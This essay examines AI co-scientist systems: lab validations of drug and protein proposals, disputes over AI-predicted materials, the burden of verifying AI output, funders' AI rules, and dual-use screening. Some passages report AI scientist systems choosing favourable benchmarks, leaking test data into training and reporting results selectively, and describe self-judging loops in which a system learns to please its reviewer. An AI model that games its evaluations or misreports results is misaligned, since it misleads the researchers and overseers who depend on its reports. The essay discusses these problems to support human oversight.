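Co-Scientist proposed new epigenetic targets for treating liver fibrosis, the buildup of scar tissue in the liver. These targets are molecules that help control which genes are active. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested drugs against three proposed targets in hepatic organoids, small clusters of human cells grown to imitate liver tissue. Drugs against two of the three reduced fibrosis. The organoids also showed signs of liver cell regeneration.

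This work came closer to having a comparison group. Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led it, also chose two targets from the literature. The drugs against his targets did not work, while those against two of Co-Scientist's three did. But if exactly two of the five choices were going to work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. The design is worth repeating with fifty choices instead of five.

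An organoid is a better model than a layer of identical cells, because several cell types interact in it. But it has no blood supply or immune system, and fibrosis in people develops over years. A first experiment supports the finding, but no one has yet shown whether it is useful.

These hypotheses are all fairly easy to check. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both *Nature* papers present only biological data and mostly straightforward hypotheses that a given drug will work for a given disease. A laboratory can test such a claim in a dish within weeks. The results are little evidence of how well an AI co-scientist would do with a theory of why a disease starts, which might take years to test.

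### Robin's eye-disease candidate

Robin's main result concerns dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows and recycles worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells (phagocytosis), but in patients this process works poorly. After reviewing 151 papers on the disease, Robin proposed treating it with a drug that increases phagocytosis. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested candidate drugs.

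The first five candidates the researchers tested included Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Cells treated with it swallowed more, and Robin suggested further candidates. The researchers tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Robin's analysis agent and a human analyst both found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis, so the direction of the effect looks sound. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the agent's estimate was more than four times the human's. The human analysis had one extra step, removing background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that signal as minimal, so this step doesn't explain most of the gap. Anyone who planned a trial using the larger estimate could badly overestimate the benefit.

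The comparison between the drugs is also uneven, because the researchers tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. They took concentrations from the literature and used the highest when they found several. Ripasudil may have performed better because the cells got more of it. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

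To explain the effect, Robin also suggested measuring which genes became more or less active. Activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, rose threefold. This could matter because fatty deposits are part of the disease. But the researchers had treated the cells with Y-27632, not ripasudil, and they do not know whether the change is specific to the drug or happens whenever phagocytosis rises.

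#### How new the idea was

Whether ripasudil was a discovery depends mostly on how broadly one states the claim. The preprint's abstract says that nobody had ever proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Its discussion section makes a more guarded claim about all ROCK inhibitors, which is that Robin was the first to propose them for the disease "for their effect on phagocytosis". That claim would still be true if someone had earlier suggested a ROCK inhibitor for dry macular degeneration for some other reason.

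The components of Robin's idea were not new. Ghareeb and colleagues cite earlier suggestions of ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina, and experiments in which Y-27632 restored phagocytosis in the relevant cells. They traced Robin's idea to a single paper in its literature search, which showed that Y-27632 helped poorly performing cells from human donors. A sceptic can reasonably say that Robin applied a known effect of a known class of drug to a disease in which that effect was obviously desirable.

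In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist and co-author, explains that the wet and dry forms of the disease share early changes but have different genetic risk factors and diverge considerably as they progress. A suggestion for the wet form therefore does not automatically apply to the dry one. This is a fair answer to part of the objection, but it doesn't make the step from Y-27632 to ripasudil look large.

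Robin's finding seems to be a new connection between published facts, and the preprint similarly says that Robin synthesised insights already in the literature. Such connections can be valuable. The preprint gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Scientists understood its molecular action by 2010 but took another ten years to discover that it could protect hearing.

The *Nature* version drops some of the stronger wording. The 2025 abstract described "a novel treatment" and a candidate that Robin had "identified and validated". The *Nature* abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates" and reports efficacy confirmed in vitro. It also adds a second compound, KL001, and calls ABCA1 a possible new target. The claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease remains.

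FutureHouse introduced Robin as a way to propose and "pre-clinically validate" treatments for any human disease, which is a broad claim to base on a cell test. The test used a standard laboratory cell line and fluorescent beads in place of the debris that the cells swallow in the eye. FutureHouse's account now includes a May 2026 update on validation in primary human cells, which come directly from donors. This makes the cellular effect more credible, but a clinical trial would be needed to show whether more phagocytosis preserves patients' sight.

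### Protein designs that bind their targets

In November 2026 OpenAI published laboratory results from a much larger sample. Its GPT-6.2 model designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins, and the company Onava made and tested them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets. The exact 95% interval is about 8% to 15%, far narrower than the interval for three drugs out of five.

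An average over five targets can still mislead. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 35 successful designs, more than half of them for one target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. A laboratory with a new target cannot assume that one design in ten will work, because it might get many binders or none.

An 11% success rate is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once, since it may need only one good binder. The rate is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, as 凤凰网 notes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of targets.

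OpenAI's models did better at changing proteins that already worked. Onava tested 182 new versions of the binding loops of six nanobodies, and 70% bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 66% still bound. These rates are not comparable with 10.9%, because the models started from proteins that already bound their targets, either naturally or through earlier engineering.

Computer tests gave more favourable results. On MotifBench, which asks for a protein built around a fixed structural feature, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's best internal model met the criteria, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model used for the small binders in the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A reader who sees the 43.7% beside the laboratory results could easily assume that both came from the same model. OpenAI acknowledges that some benchmark scores may partly reflect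 memorised data.

Specialised models helped here too, supplying the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and selecting the candidates for testing, so the 10.9% reflects the whole process, not GPT-6.2 alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* modestly describes the finding as "evidence of binding across five targets". It also lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety as matters for later tests. Binding is an early step in developing a medicine, and a protein that binds the right target can still be useless if it also binds many others.

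### Closed loops and who judges the result

In a closed loop, the results of each experiment go back to the system, which then chooses the next one. This can speed up research, but it raises the question of who decides that a result is good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, classified only nine systems as closed-loop. In seven of them, a mechanical or executable check closed the loop, such as a simulator or a program that must run correctly. For an eighth, the survey had only the developers' claims. The ninth, CAMEO, had external validation by physical experiment. It is a system for optimising materials that dates from 2020 and contains no large language model.

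The survey's main concern is loops in which one language model judges another. A system repeatedly scored by its own reviewer will repeat whatever raises its score, whether that is a better argument or a phrase that happens to score well. A laboratory measurement is much harder to influence through wording. If the reviewer accepts an invented result, it can enter the system's store of knowledge, and later runs will treat it as established.

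*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that different evaluators are needed to judge whether an instrument worked and whether a scientific result is valid. The case of ChemAgents and its unconfirmed products fits this argument. A log can show that a machine heated a flask correctly, but it takes chemical analysis and an expert to decide whether the product is what the chemist wanted and whether it matters.

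*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, the study that connected Co-Scientist to a reactor, also needs careful reading because its 450 double-blind reviews by 30 experts were of AI-generated papers, not laboratory findings. The study found that Co-Scientist's reliability modules reduced hallucination and plagiarism and improved research safety. Those are real improvements in a manuscript, but a paper can be original and free of invented references and still reach a false conclusion.

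The laboratory parts of the study are separate and smaller. In one, Co-Scientist used only sparse images to predict how engineered *E. coli* bacteria would spread in patterns as the amount of a chemical signal changed. Its predictions matched the laboratory's unpublished measurements. Unpublished results make a good test because the model cannot have read them, provided nobody leaks the answer through the question or the attached files. An earlier Co-Scientist hypothesis about gene transfer between bacteria faced a similar test.

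The team's caution about the atomic structure of its reactor-grown film has a history in materials science.

### GNoME, the A-Lab and what counts as a new material

In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers that seemed to show AI transforming the discovery of materials. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if its energy is no higher than that of any mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms:

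$$\Delta E = E_{\text{crystal}} - E_{\text{best competing mixture}} \le 0$$

GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable by comparison with earlier databases. After also comparing them with one another, the team kept about 381,000 as the most stable. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is encouraging evidence that the method works, but 736 is about 0.2% of 381,000. The rest were plausible because a calculation predicted that they should be stable. This calculation normally describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, and it does not show how to make the material or what it would be useful for.

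The other paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, described the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software proposed recipes based on the literature, and robots mixed and heated powders. The robots then measured how each product scattered X-rays, and machine-learning models compared the pattern with the one expected from the target. If the yield was low, the system tried another recipe.

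Forty-one successes out of 58 is 71%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 82%. The sample is more than ten times as large as the leukaemia one. The dispute that followed was about whether the 41 results were correctly counted as successes, which the interval doesn't account for.

#### The critiques

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objection concerned disorder. The predicted crystals had each element in its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals two elements share the same positions more or less at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so software that looks only for the ordered version will report a match even when the product is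 disordered.

They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. The robots might have made a good powder, and the system might have assigned it the wrong structure and called it new. They also found that automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable enough to identify structures on its own.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined a sample of GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Some were trivial variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use. They preferred to call the predictions "compounds" rather than "materials", because in their view a material must have a function. A physicist who only wants a map of stable crystals may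 find this standard too strict, but it is fair for anyone who advertises new batteries and superconductors.

#### Replies and better tests

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, responded to the early criticism by accepting that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software had. He maintained that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That defends the A-Lab as a demonstration of robotics but leaves the claim of 41 novel materials in doubt. Google DeepMind stood by the GNoME paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted structures that other laboratories had made.

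The problem of disorder arose again with MatterGen, a system that generates crystals with requested properties, which Microsoft researchers described in January 2025. Their partners made one of the proposed crystals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. In a preprint later that year, Mikkel Juelsholt argued that it was the same as a disordered compound reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. The compound's measured stiffness was reasonably close to the requested value, so the method may be useful even if this compound was not new.

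Tests of the prediction step have improved. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell et al., 2025) showed that a model with a small average error can still produce many false positives. Many candidate crystals lie very close to the stability threshold, $\Delta E = 0$, where a tiny error makes an unstable compound appear stable. The benchmark therefore scores models on whether they correctly classify crystals as stable or unstable, which is what chemists need to know when choosing what to make.

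Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a new furnace system that will let the A-Lab follow each synthesis as it happens. Until now, researchers have known only what went in and what came out. A record of the reactions in between should help them explain why a recipe failed, but it will not by itself distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. That requires a suitable measurement and a crystallographer who tries to prove the match wrong.

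### The productivity paper that MIT disowned

People can fail at checking even when software plays no part in it. In late 2024 an MIT doctoral student posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which claimed to describe what happened when a large US company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at its materials laboratory. It claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the company's product innovation rose by 17%. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work, and newspapers covered it widely.

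In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised questions about the study with Acemoglu and Autor, who reported these to MIT. In May the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked that the paper be removed from the preprint server where the student had posted it and withdrawn from consideration at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. MIT said the student was no longer at the university. It did not publish its findings, citing privacy law, so outsiders still cannot see exactly what was wrong.

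The early readers had mostly judged whether the results were plausible and interesting, which they were. Confirming them would have meant contacting the company, or at least having someone independent inspect the original records. The paper's precise percentages and large sample could not replace that check. The A-Lab's results had a similar problem, since attempting 58 targets did not make a doubtful X-ray match any more reliable.

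The episode also matters for AI co-scientists that check their hypotheses against published work. In early 2025, a literature search would have found a detailed study with eminent supporters and no warning. Articles that cite the study remain online, and an AI system that reads them without looking up the study itself may still treat its figures as evidence.

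## The limited capacity to test and review proposals

Someone could have exposed the MIT student's paper earlier by contacting the company, but checks like that take time from people who have other work. The verification burden is the expert time, laboratory capacity and money needed to check whether AI proposals are correct. Someone with the right training has to read each proposal and the papers behind it. A laboratory needs staff, equipment and materials to test the proposals that pass this reading. Peer reviewers, mostly scientists with their own research, read the grant applications before the experiments and the papers after them.

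AI has made proposals much easier to generate, but not to test. Another Co-Scientist run would need only some computing to give the leukaemia researchers 30 more candidates, but the oncologists would need another three hours to choose among them, and the laboratory would have no more capacity to test them.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much this limits the gain. If proposing takes up a share $p$ of a project's time, and AI makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

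$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If generating proposals takes a tenth of a project's time, AI that made this step instant would shorten the project by only a tenth.

The formula leaves out the quality of the proposals, which could matter more. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it ranked the team's unpublished answer first among five. If the team had started with that answer, it could have skipped years of work on wrong ideas, but it would still have needed the experiments that confirmed the right one.

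A laboratory has to test ten proposals on average to find a true one if one in ten is true, but only five if one in five is true. An AI co-scientist therefore reduces the amount of testing needed if it raises the share of true proposals, and increases it if it mostly produces more proposals. Laboratories have so far tested too few proposals to show which effect is larger.

### Why mathematics is a poor guide to biology

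Checking has also become easier in mathematics. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia also works on proofs in ordinary language. It pairs a generator with a verifier that sends flawed drafts back. In February 2026 it solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. People can still become the bottleneck. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", because mathematicians have to read a correct proof to learn anything from it.

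Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Whether a drug reduces scarring depends on the cells, the dose and the patient, while a valid proof is valid everywhere. Nobody can deduce the drug's effect from the literature, which has gaps and errors. Faster computers don't shorten the time that cells need to grow or the years that a trial in a slow disease can take. Luong hopes that mathematics will be a testbed for the rest of science. This seems plausible for the parts of biology that scientists do in code, such as statistical analysis, but much less so for experiments.

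### Google DeepMind's case for more capacity

Google DeepMind published *Conjecture Machines* in July 2026 after interviewing ten of its researchers and engineers. The paper divides research into having ideas, finding the best candidate solution and validating it. AI agents already help with the first two, but experiments remain slow and expensive, so untested ideas pile up. Google DeepMind calls this the validation bottleneck.

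It makes four recommendations to governments and funders:

1. Give scientists access to the best agents, and let them choose without long approvals or complex procurement.
2. Make public data usable by agents, with privacy protection and audits for sensitive data such as genomics and virology.
3. Pay for more testing, by opening existing public facilities to outside researchers and by building automated laboratories that many institutions can share.
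4. Let peer reviewers use agents, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors.

Google sells Co-Scientist to organisations, so it stands to gain from these recommendations. The first and fourth would bring it users, the second would make its product more useful, and the third would have taxpayers fund the tests that turn the product's output into discoveries. The argument could still be right, and parts of it do not promote the product. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, told the interviewers that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output. Catching it may take a scientist with deep expertise. Google DeepMind has also built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it pays some independent scientists to test what its agents propose.

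More agents will not shorten the queue for experiments unless their proposals are also better. Automated laboratories can shorten it where the experiment is repetitive and the measurement is reliable, as with the binding tests on OpenAI's proteins. Google DeepMind concedes that such laboratories are expensive, still at an early stage and suitable only for some fields. The A-Lab's robots worked quickly, but chemists then had to re-examine the products, so interpretation replaced synthesis as the bottleneck.

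### Filtering proposals instead

Another approach is to choose more carefully which proposals people review. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Mo (2026) proposes checkpoints at which an agent must stop for human review. These could come when the agent moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis, when its confidence drops, when it has used a set amount of computing or run a set number of experiments, or when its results look odd. Software would check everything for consistency and basic statistical errors, people would inspect random samples and flagged items, and only high-stakes claims would get a full human review. As in the Oak Ridge roadmap, agents with a good record would get lighter checks.

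Sampling works better for common errors than for rare ones. If a fraction $e$ of an agent's outputs contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of $n$ outputs includes at least one of them is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-e)^n$$

If 2% of outputs contain an error, more than a third of random samples of 50 will contain no errors, so even a reviewer who recognises every error would miss the problem. That may be tolerable for crystal recipes, where the next measurement will probably reveal the mistake, but not for a proposal that could injure somebody.

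Mo also wants software to log an agent's work automatically. An evaluation of two open-source AI scientist systems found that they chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training and reported results selectively. Readers could easily overlook these faults in the finished paper, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to find them. Logging also requires storage and risks exposing sensitive data.

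Mo's estimate of the problem's size is less convincing. Mo projects that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it will grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. To get these figures, Mo assumes that human checking capacity stays constant and extrapolates from the length of the tasks that agents can complete. But an agent that can do a longer task does not necessarily produce more claims to check.

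A laboratory can start filtering proposals much sooner than it can build a robot facility, so filtering is the better first step. The laboratory will still need spare capacity to test some of the rejected proposals, because that is the only way to learn whether the filter rejects good ones.

### More applications, and better written ones

The best figures on this burden come from peer review of grant applications. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis by the Research on Research Institute of 12 funders around the world. Applications in 2025 were on average 57% above their 2022 level, and those for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships were up 142%. The applications also looked better, with only 5% falling below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018.

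AI is an obvious possible cause of the changes because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote up the analysis in *Nature*, say the changes cannot yet be attributed to it. Another cause is tighter finances, which leave researchers with fewer opportunities and more pressure to win them, as Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*.

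Applications to the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of frontier research, show how hard it is to separate the causes of rising application numbers. The 2026 call for Starting Grants drew 4,807 applications, up 22.4% on the previous call, according to the ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). The 2027 call drew 7,710, about 60% more, for 373 planned grants. However, the ERC had also opened the scheme to researchers up to ten years after their doctorate, as Think Ordo! (2026) notes in *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus*. Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established scientists, rose by only 3.9% in 2026, according to the ERC (2026). Established scientists can use the same AI tools, so the wider eligibility probably explains much of the jump in Starting Grant applications.

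The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, is also short of reviewing time. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), issued on 8 September, reports more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 funding round. That number already exceeded the previous record of 33,640 for a whole round, before the small-business applications had arrived. In most meetings, review committees will discuss only 30–35% of applications, instead of about half. NIH introduced the shorter procedure to catch up after a government shutdown in 2025 and kept it because of the volume of applications, which it does not attribute to AI.

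More polished writing alone does not seem to win more funding. *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026), a European Commission working paper, covers every application by a firm to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. By the end of 2024, about 40% of abstracts showed signs of AI-modified text. Proposals that relied heavily on AI text scored lower, but comparisons of repeated submissions of the same proposal showed no sign that adopting AI had lowered the score. Younger firms and firms in countries with weaker English used AI more, so AI may have let in applicants whom the language had kept out.

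AI-written applications may also resemble one another. Коваленко (2026), in *ШІ ДОПОМАГАЄ ГОТУВАТИ ГРАНТОВІ ЗАЯВКИ, АЛЕ ЗВУЖУЄ РОЗМАЇТТЯ НАУКОВИХ ІДЕЙ*, summarises a study of about 6,000 applications to two US agencies and 131,000 funded ones. Applications with more AI-generated text were closer in meaning to projects that had already won funding. This may partly reflect which scientists use AI. Still, the finding is a bad sign for reviewers, who could once reject many weak applications for bad writing and now have to distinguish between competent, similar ones.

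### What funders require of applicants and reviewers

The large funders have chosen different rules on AI. NIH (2025) published its policy for applicants on 5 August 2025. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, sets out duties for applicants and assessors in *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. The ERC (2023) last updated its position on applicants in March 2026, when it also issued *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) for reviewers. The European Commission sets out its rules in its briefing for Horizon Europe evaluators (2025).

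| Funder | Applicants | Reviewers | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | May not submit applications, or sections, that AI substantially developed; six applications a year at most | A separate 2023 notice bars AI for analysing applications or writing critiques | Applications due from 25 September 2025 |
| UKRI | Should be open about substantive use, including help with hypotheses; may not generate an application or section without human involvement | May use AI only to refine the language of a review | As of July 2026 |
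| ERC | May use AI, including for ideas, but keep full and sole responsibility as authors | May not have AI summarise or assess a proposal or draft a review; may polish language and search for background | March 2026 |
| European Commission | Must disclose which tools they used and how, check the output and list sources | May use AI for side tasks only; may not mark a proposal down because AI helped write it | December 2025 |

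NIH limited principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, to six applications per calendar year after finding that AI tools had let some of them submit more than 40 distinct applications in one round. The limit covers new, renewal, resubmission and revision applications, but not training or conference grants. If NIH detects AI-developed text after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity. It may also disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or terminate the grant.

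The text rule is hard to apply to an AI co-scientist. NIH does not treat work that AI "substantially developed" as the applicant's original idea, but it does not define "substantially". A scientist who submitted Co-Scientist's NIH-formatted overview unchanged would clearly break the rule. A scientist who took only the top-ranked hypothesis, spent a month on it and wrote the application alone might or might not. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans "impossible to enforce". Universities now share some of the responsibility. The University of California, San Francisco requires its investigators to certify their NIH applications, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

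A numerical limit is much easier to enforce because NIH only has to count applications. But few investigators had been submitting more than six a year, so the limit could do little to reduce the total, and NIH received record numbers of applications in 2026.

UKRI and the Commission care less about where an idea came from. UKRI lists help with developing hypotheses as an example of AI use that applicants could declare, promises that declaring it will not affect the assessment, and forbids reviewers to speculate about such use. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish between how someone arrives at a claim and how they justify it. Mo gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream. On this view, reviewers should judge the hypothesis and the plan for testing it. That seems right for deciding whether a project is good, though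 NIH also wants to know whether the applicant can think of a good project without the software.

### Interviews and limits on demand

An interview can show whether applicants understand a proposal they did not write alone. The UK's Medical Research Council (MRC), part of UKRI, reopened its applicant-led grants on 7 April 2026 after a pause and now invites shortlisted applicants to a panel interview. Google DeepMind describes this as a return to interviews and lists it among the responses to AI-written applications. MRC gave different reasons in a later explanation, saying that interviews let applicants show the strength of their science and let panels explore the team's abilities and settle remaining questions.

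The procedure also saves reviewers some reading, because a panel of about 25 experts makes a shortlist first and only shortlisted applications go to detailed written review. Unsuccessful applicants may resubmit only if the MRC invites them. But interviews take a lot of experts' time, so they suit a shortlist better than a large number of first-round applications. UKRI forbids applicants to use generative AI during interviews.

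From October 2026, UKRI is adopting eight measures across its councils, including interviews for higher-risk awards, more limits on how many applications an institution may submit, and wider use of distributed peer review. In distributed peer review, applicants to a scheme review one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. It is the only one of these measures that keeps pace with demand automatically, but it means applicants must judge their competitors.

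Limits on institutions move part of the burden to universities, because they have to choose which applications to send. Salmon quotes an earlier review of UK peer review, which warned that universities may have less experience of selection and may choose badly. Limits on individuals can be unpopular. The ERC (2026) announced tighter resubmission rules on 16 April 2026 and dropped most of them on 29 April after researchers objected, keeping wider restrictions only for Synergy Grants.

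### AI as a reviewer

If AI writes more applications, funders could use AI to read them. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that UKRI supports, had let AI reject half the applications to a funding call before any person read them. After a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess them all, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October. Only that June, UKRI and other British funders had signed a revised statement saying that they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions (Wellcome, *Funders joint statement*). The statement covers its signatories and does not mention the networks they support.

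*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) gives some idea of how well such a triage might work. Yusuf had six freely downloadable models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils and compared the scores with those of the original experts. A rank correlation of 1 means that two judges ranked the applications in the same order, and 0 means that their orders were unrelated. The best model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19 on average, not far below the reviewers' 0.24 with one another. Its correlation with individual members of the final panels was 0.14, well below the panel members' 0.38 with one another.

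If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation $r$ between two judges gives the share of one judge's upper half that lands in the other's lower half:

$$q = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.14, rejecting the half of the applications that the model ranked lowest would discard about 46% of those that a given panel member would place in the upper half. The figure would be 50% for a coin toss and about 38% for another panel member's ranking, so panel members are not especially reliable either. Yusuf concludes that the model is too weak for the final stage but might help to identify the weakest applications or replace one of several reviewers. The study used small models, and the strongest current ones may do better.

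UKRI plans a retrospective trial that will compare AI judgements of past applications with the decisions people made. This is a safe way to start because it won't affect anyone's funding. But agreement with past panels is an imperfect target, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have found.

Google DeepMind's more modest idea, letting reviewers use agents to find errors, conflicts with the ERC's rules. ERC reviewers may not ask a model to assess a proposal's methods or check their own review for important omissions, even on a private computer where nothing leaks. The ban on uploading proposals to public chatbots is easy to defend because it protects applicants' ideas. The wider ban also denies tired reviewers the help of a tool that could spot a wrong sample size. The ERC presumably fears that reviewers would soon ask the same tool for an opinion on everything else.

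### Public money for testing

Governments have begun to pay for more laboratory capacity. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories. The Genesis Mission will connect the experimental facilities of the US National Laboratories with universities and AI companies. Britain already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory.

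In January 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, announced 12 projects to develop AI scientists, each with about £500,000 for nine months. Such projects may produce more hypotheses as well as more ways to test them.

Repeating experiments also needs money. In October 2026 NIH announced plans for R3PEATS, a programme that will support research, infrastructure and training in rigour and reproducibility, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026). NIH also plans its first office for metascience, the study of how science works.

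Public funding lets governments attach oversight conditions. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 requires vetting of users, cybersecurity standards, and policies on who owns discoveries from AI-directed experiments. These conditions protect data and property but do not require a person to approve a research direction that an AI system proposes.

The rules on grant applications come closer to that, since they make a named person responsible for the idea or call for disclosure of the AI that helped with it. But funders do not consistently assess the AI system itself. The Commission used to ask applicants to show that their AI tools were technically robust, but since its 2025 work programme it has done so only where a topic's conditions require it. A project that plans to choose its experiments with an AI co-scientist could therefore win a Horizon Europe grant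 without anyone assessing the co-scientist.

### Learning to judge while checking AI

Checking a hypothesis takes judgement that scientists mostly acquire by testing their own ideas and seeing them fail. Much of this knowledge is tacit, such as how to get a difficult cell line to grow, so trainees cannot learn it from papers. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight. That could suit an experienced scientist well, but a doctoral student who began this way would be looking for errors with little experience of testing their own ideas.

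Junior scientists are also the cheapest people to assign to checking and the least likely to catch Natarajan's invented claim on page 10. If they miss it, the laboratory wastes an experiment. If they spend their training checking other people's AI proposals, the field may later have fewer experts who can do this work, and the verification burden will grow even if the number of proposals does not.

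Google DeepMind acknowledges that agents could "de-skill" new scientists, and suggests structured periods of training without agents, as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. It also wants agents to show their reasoning so that users can learn from it. The first suggestion is easier to put into practice. Students could write down their candidates before seeing the AI system's list, as in the test for anchoring. The experimental results would later give them feedback on both their own judgement and the system's.

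Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on written proposals and more on the record of the investigator and the team, which AI cannot produce so easily. Google DeepMind notes that this could favour established scientists. In the United States, the average age at which researchers first lead a major NIH grant had already risen from 38 in 1995 to 42 in 2025. Interviews suit newcomers better, because they can show that they understand their project before they have a long list of publications. The MRC lets up to three members of a team attend.

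## Dual-use screening inside AI co-scientists

Developers of AI co-scientists restrict access to their systems and build filters into them, because they cannot rely on users to catch dangerous proposals. A scientist who checks proposals for mistakes may notice a dangerous one, but some users might want something dangerous, and honest users may not know the hazards of an unfamiliar field.

Filtering is hard because the same knowledge can often be used to treat people or to harm them. Vaccine researchers study how a virus enters cells, and toxicologists study how a poison works so that doctors can treat poisoning. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues warned that AI systems built for drug discovery could also help people design harmful molecules.

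### What a filter has to take into account

A filter for an AI co-scientist has to account for who is asking, what for, and how much practical detail the answer would contain, as well as the topic. A filter that blocked every question about viruses and poisons would be easy to build, but it would mostly block people who protect others from them. For example, a question about why an infection is more severe in some patients has the same topic whether the person asking runs a hospital's infection unit or has no connection to medicine, and whether they want a short explanation or a laboratory protocol.

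Purpose is the hardest of these to judge because the system has only the user's text to go on, while the level of detail is easier to see. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey in which more than 100 national security experts said that AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. Their top concern was biology that could cause a pandemic, not chemical attacks. A general explanation does little for someone without laboratory skills, but step-by-step instructions could help them a lot.

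This is a difficulty for AI co-scientists because much of what they offer is practical detail. Testability helps a proposal rise in Co-Scientist's tournament, but it could also increase the risk from a dangerous proposal.

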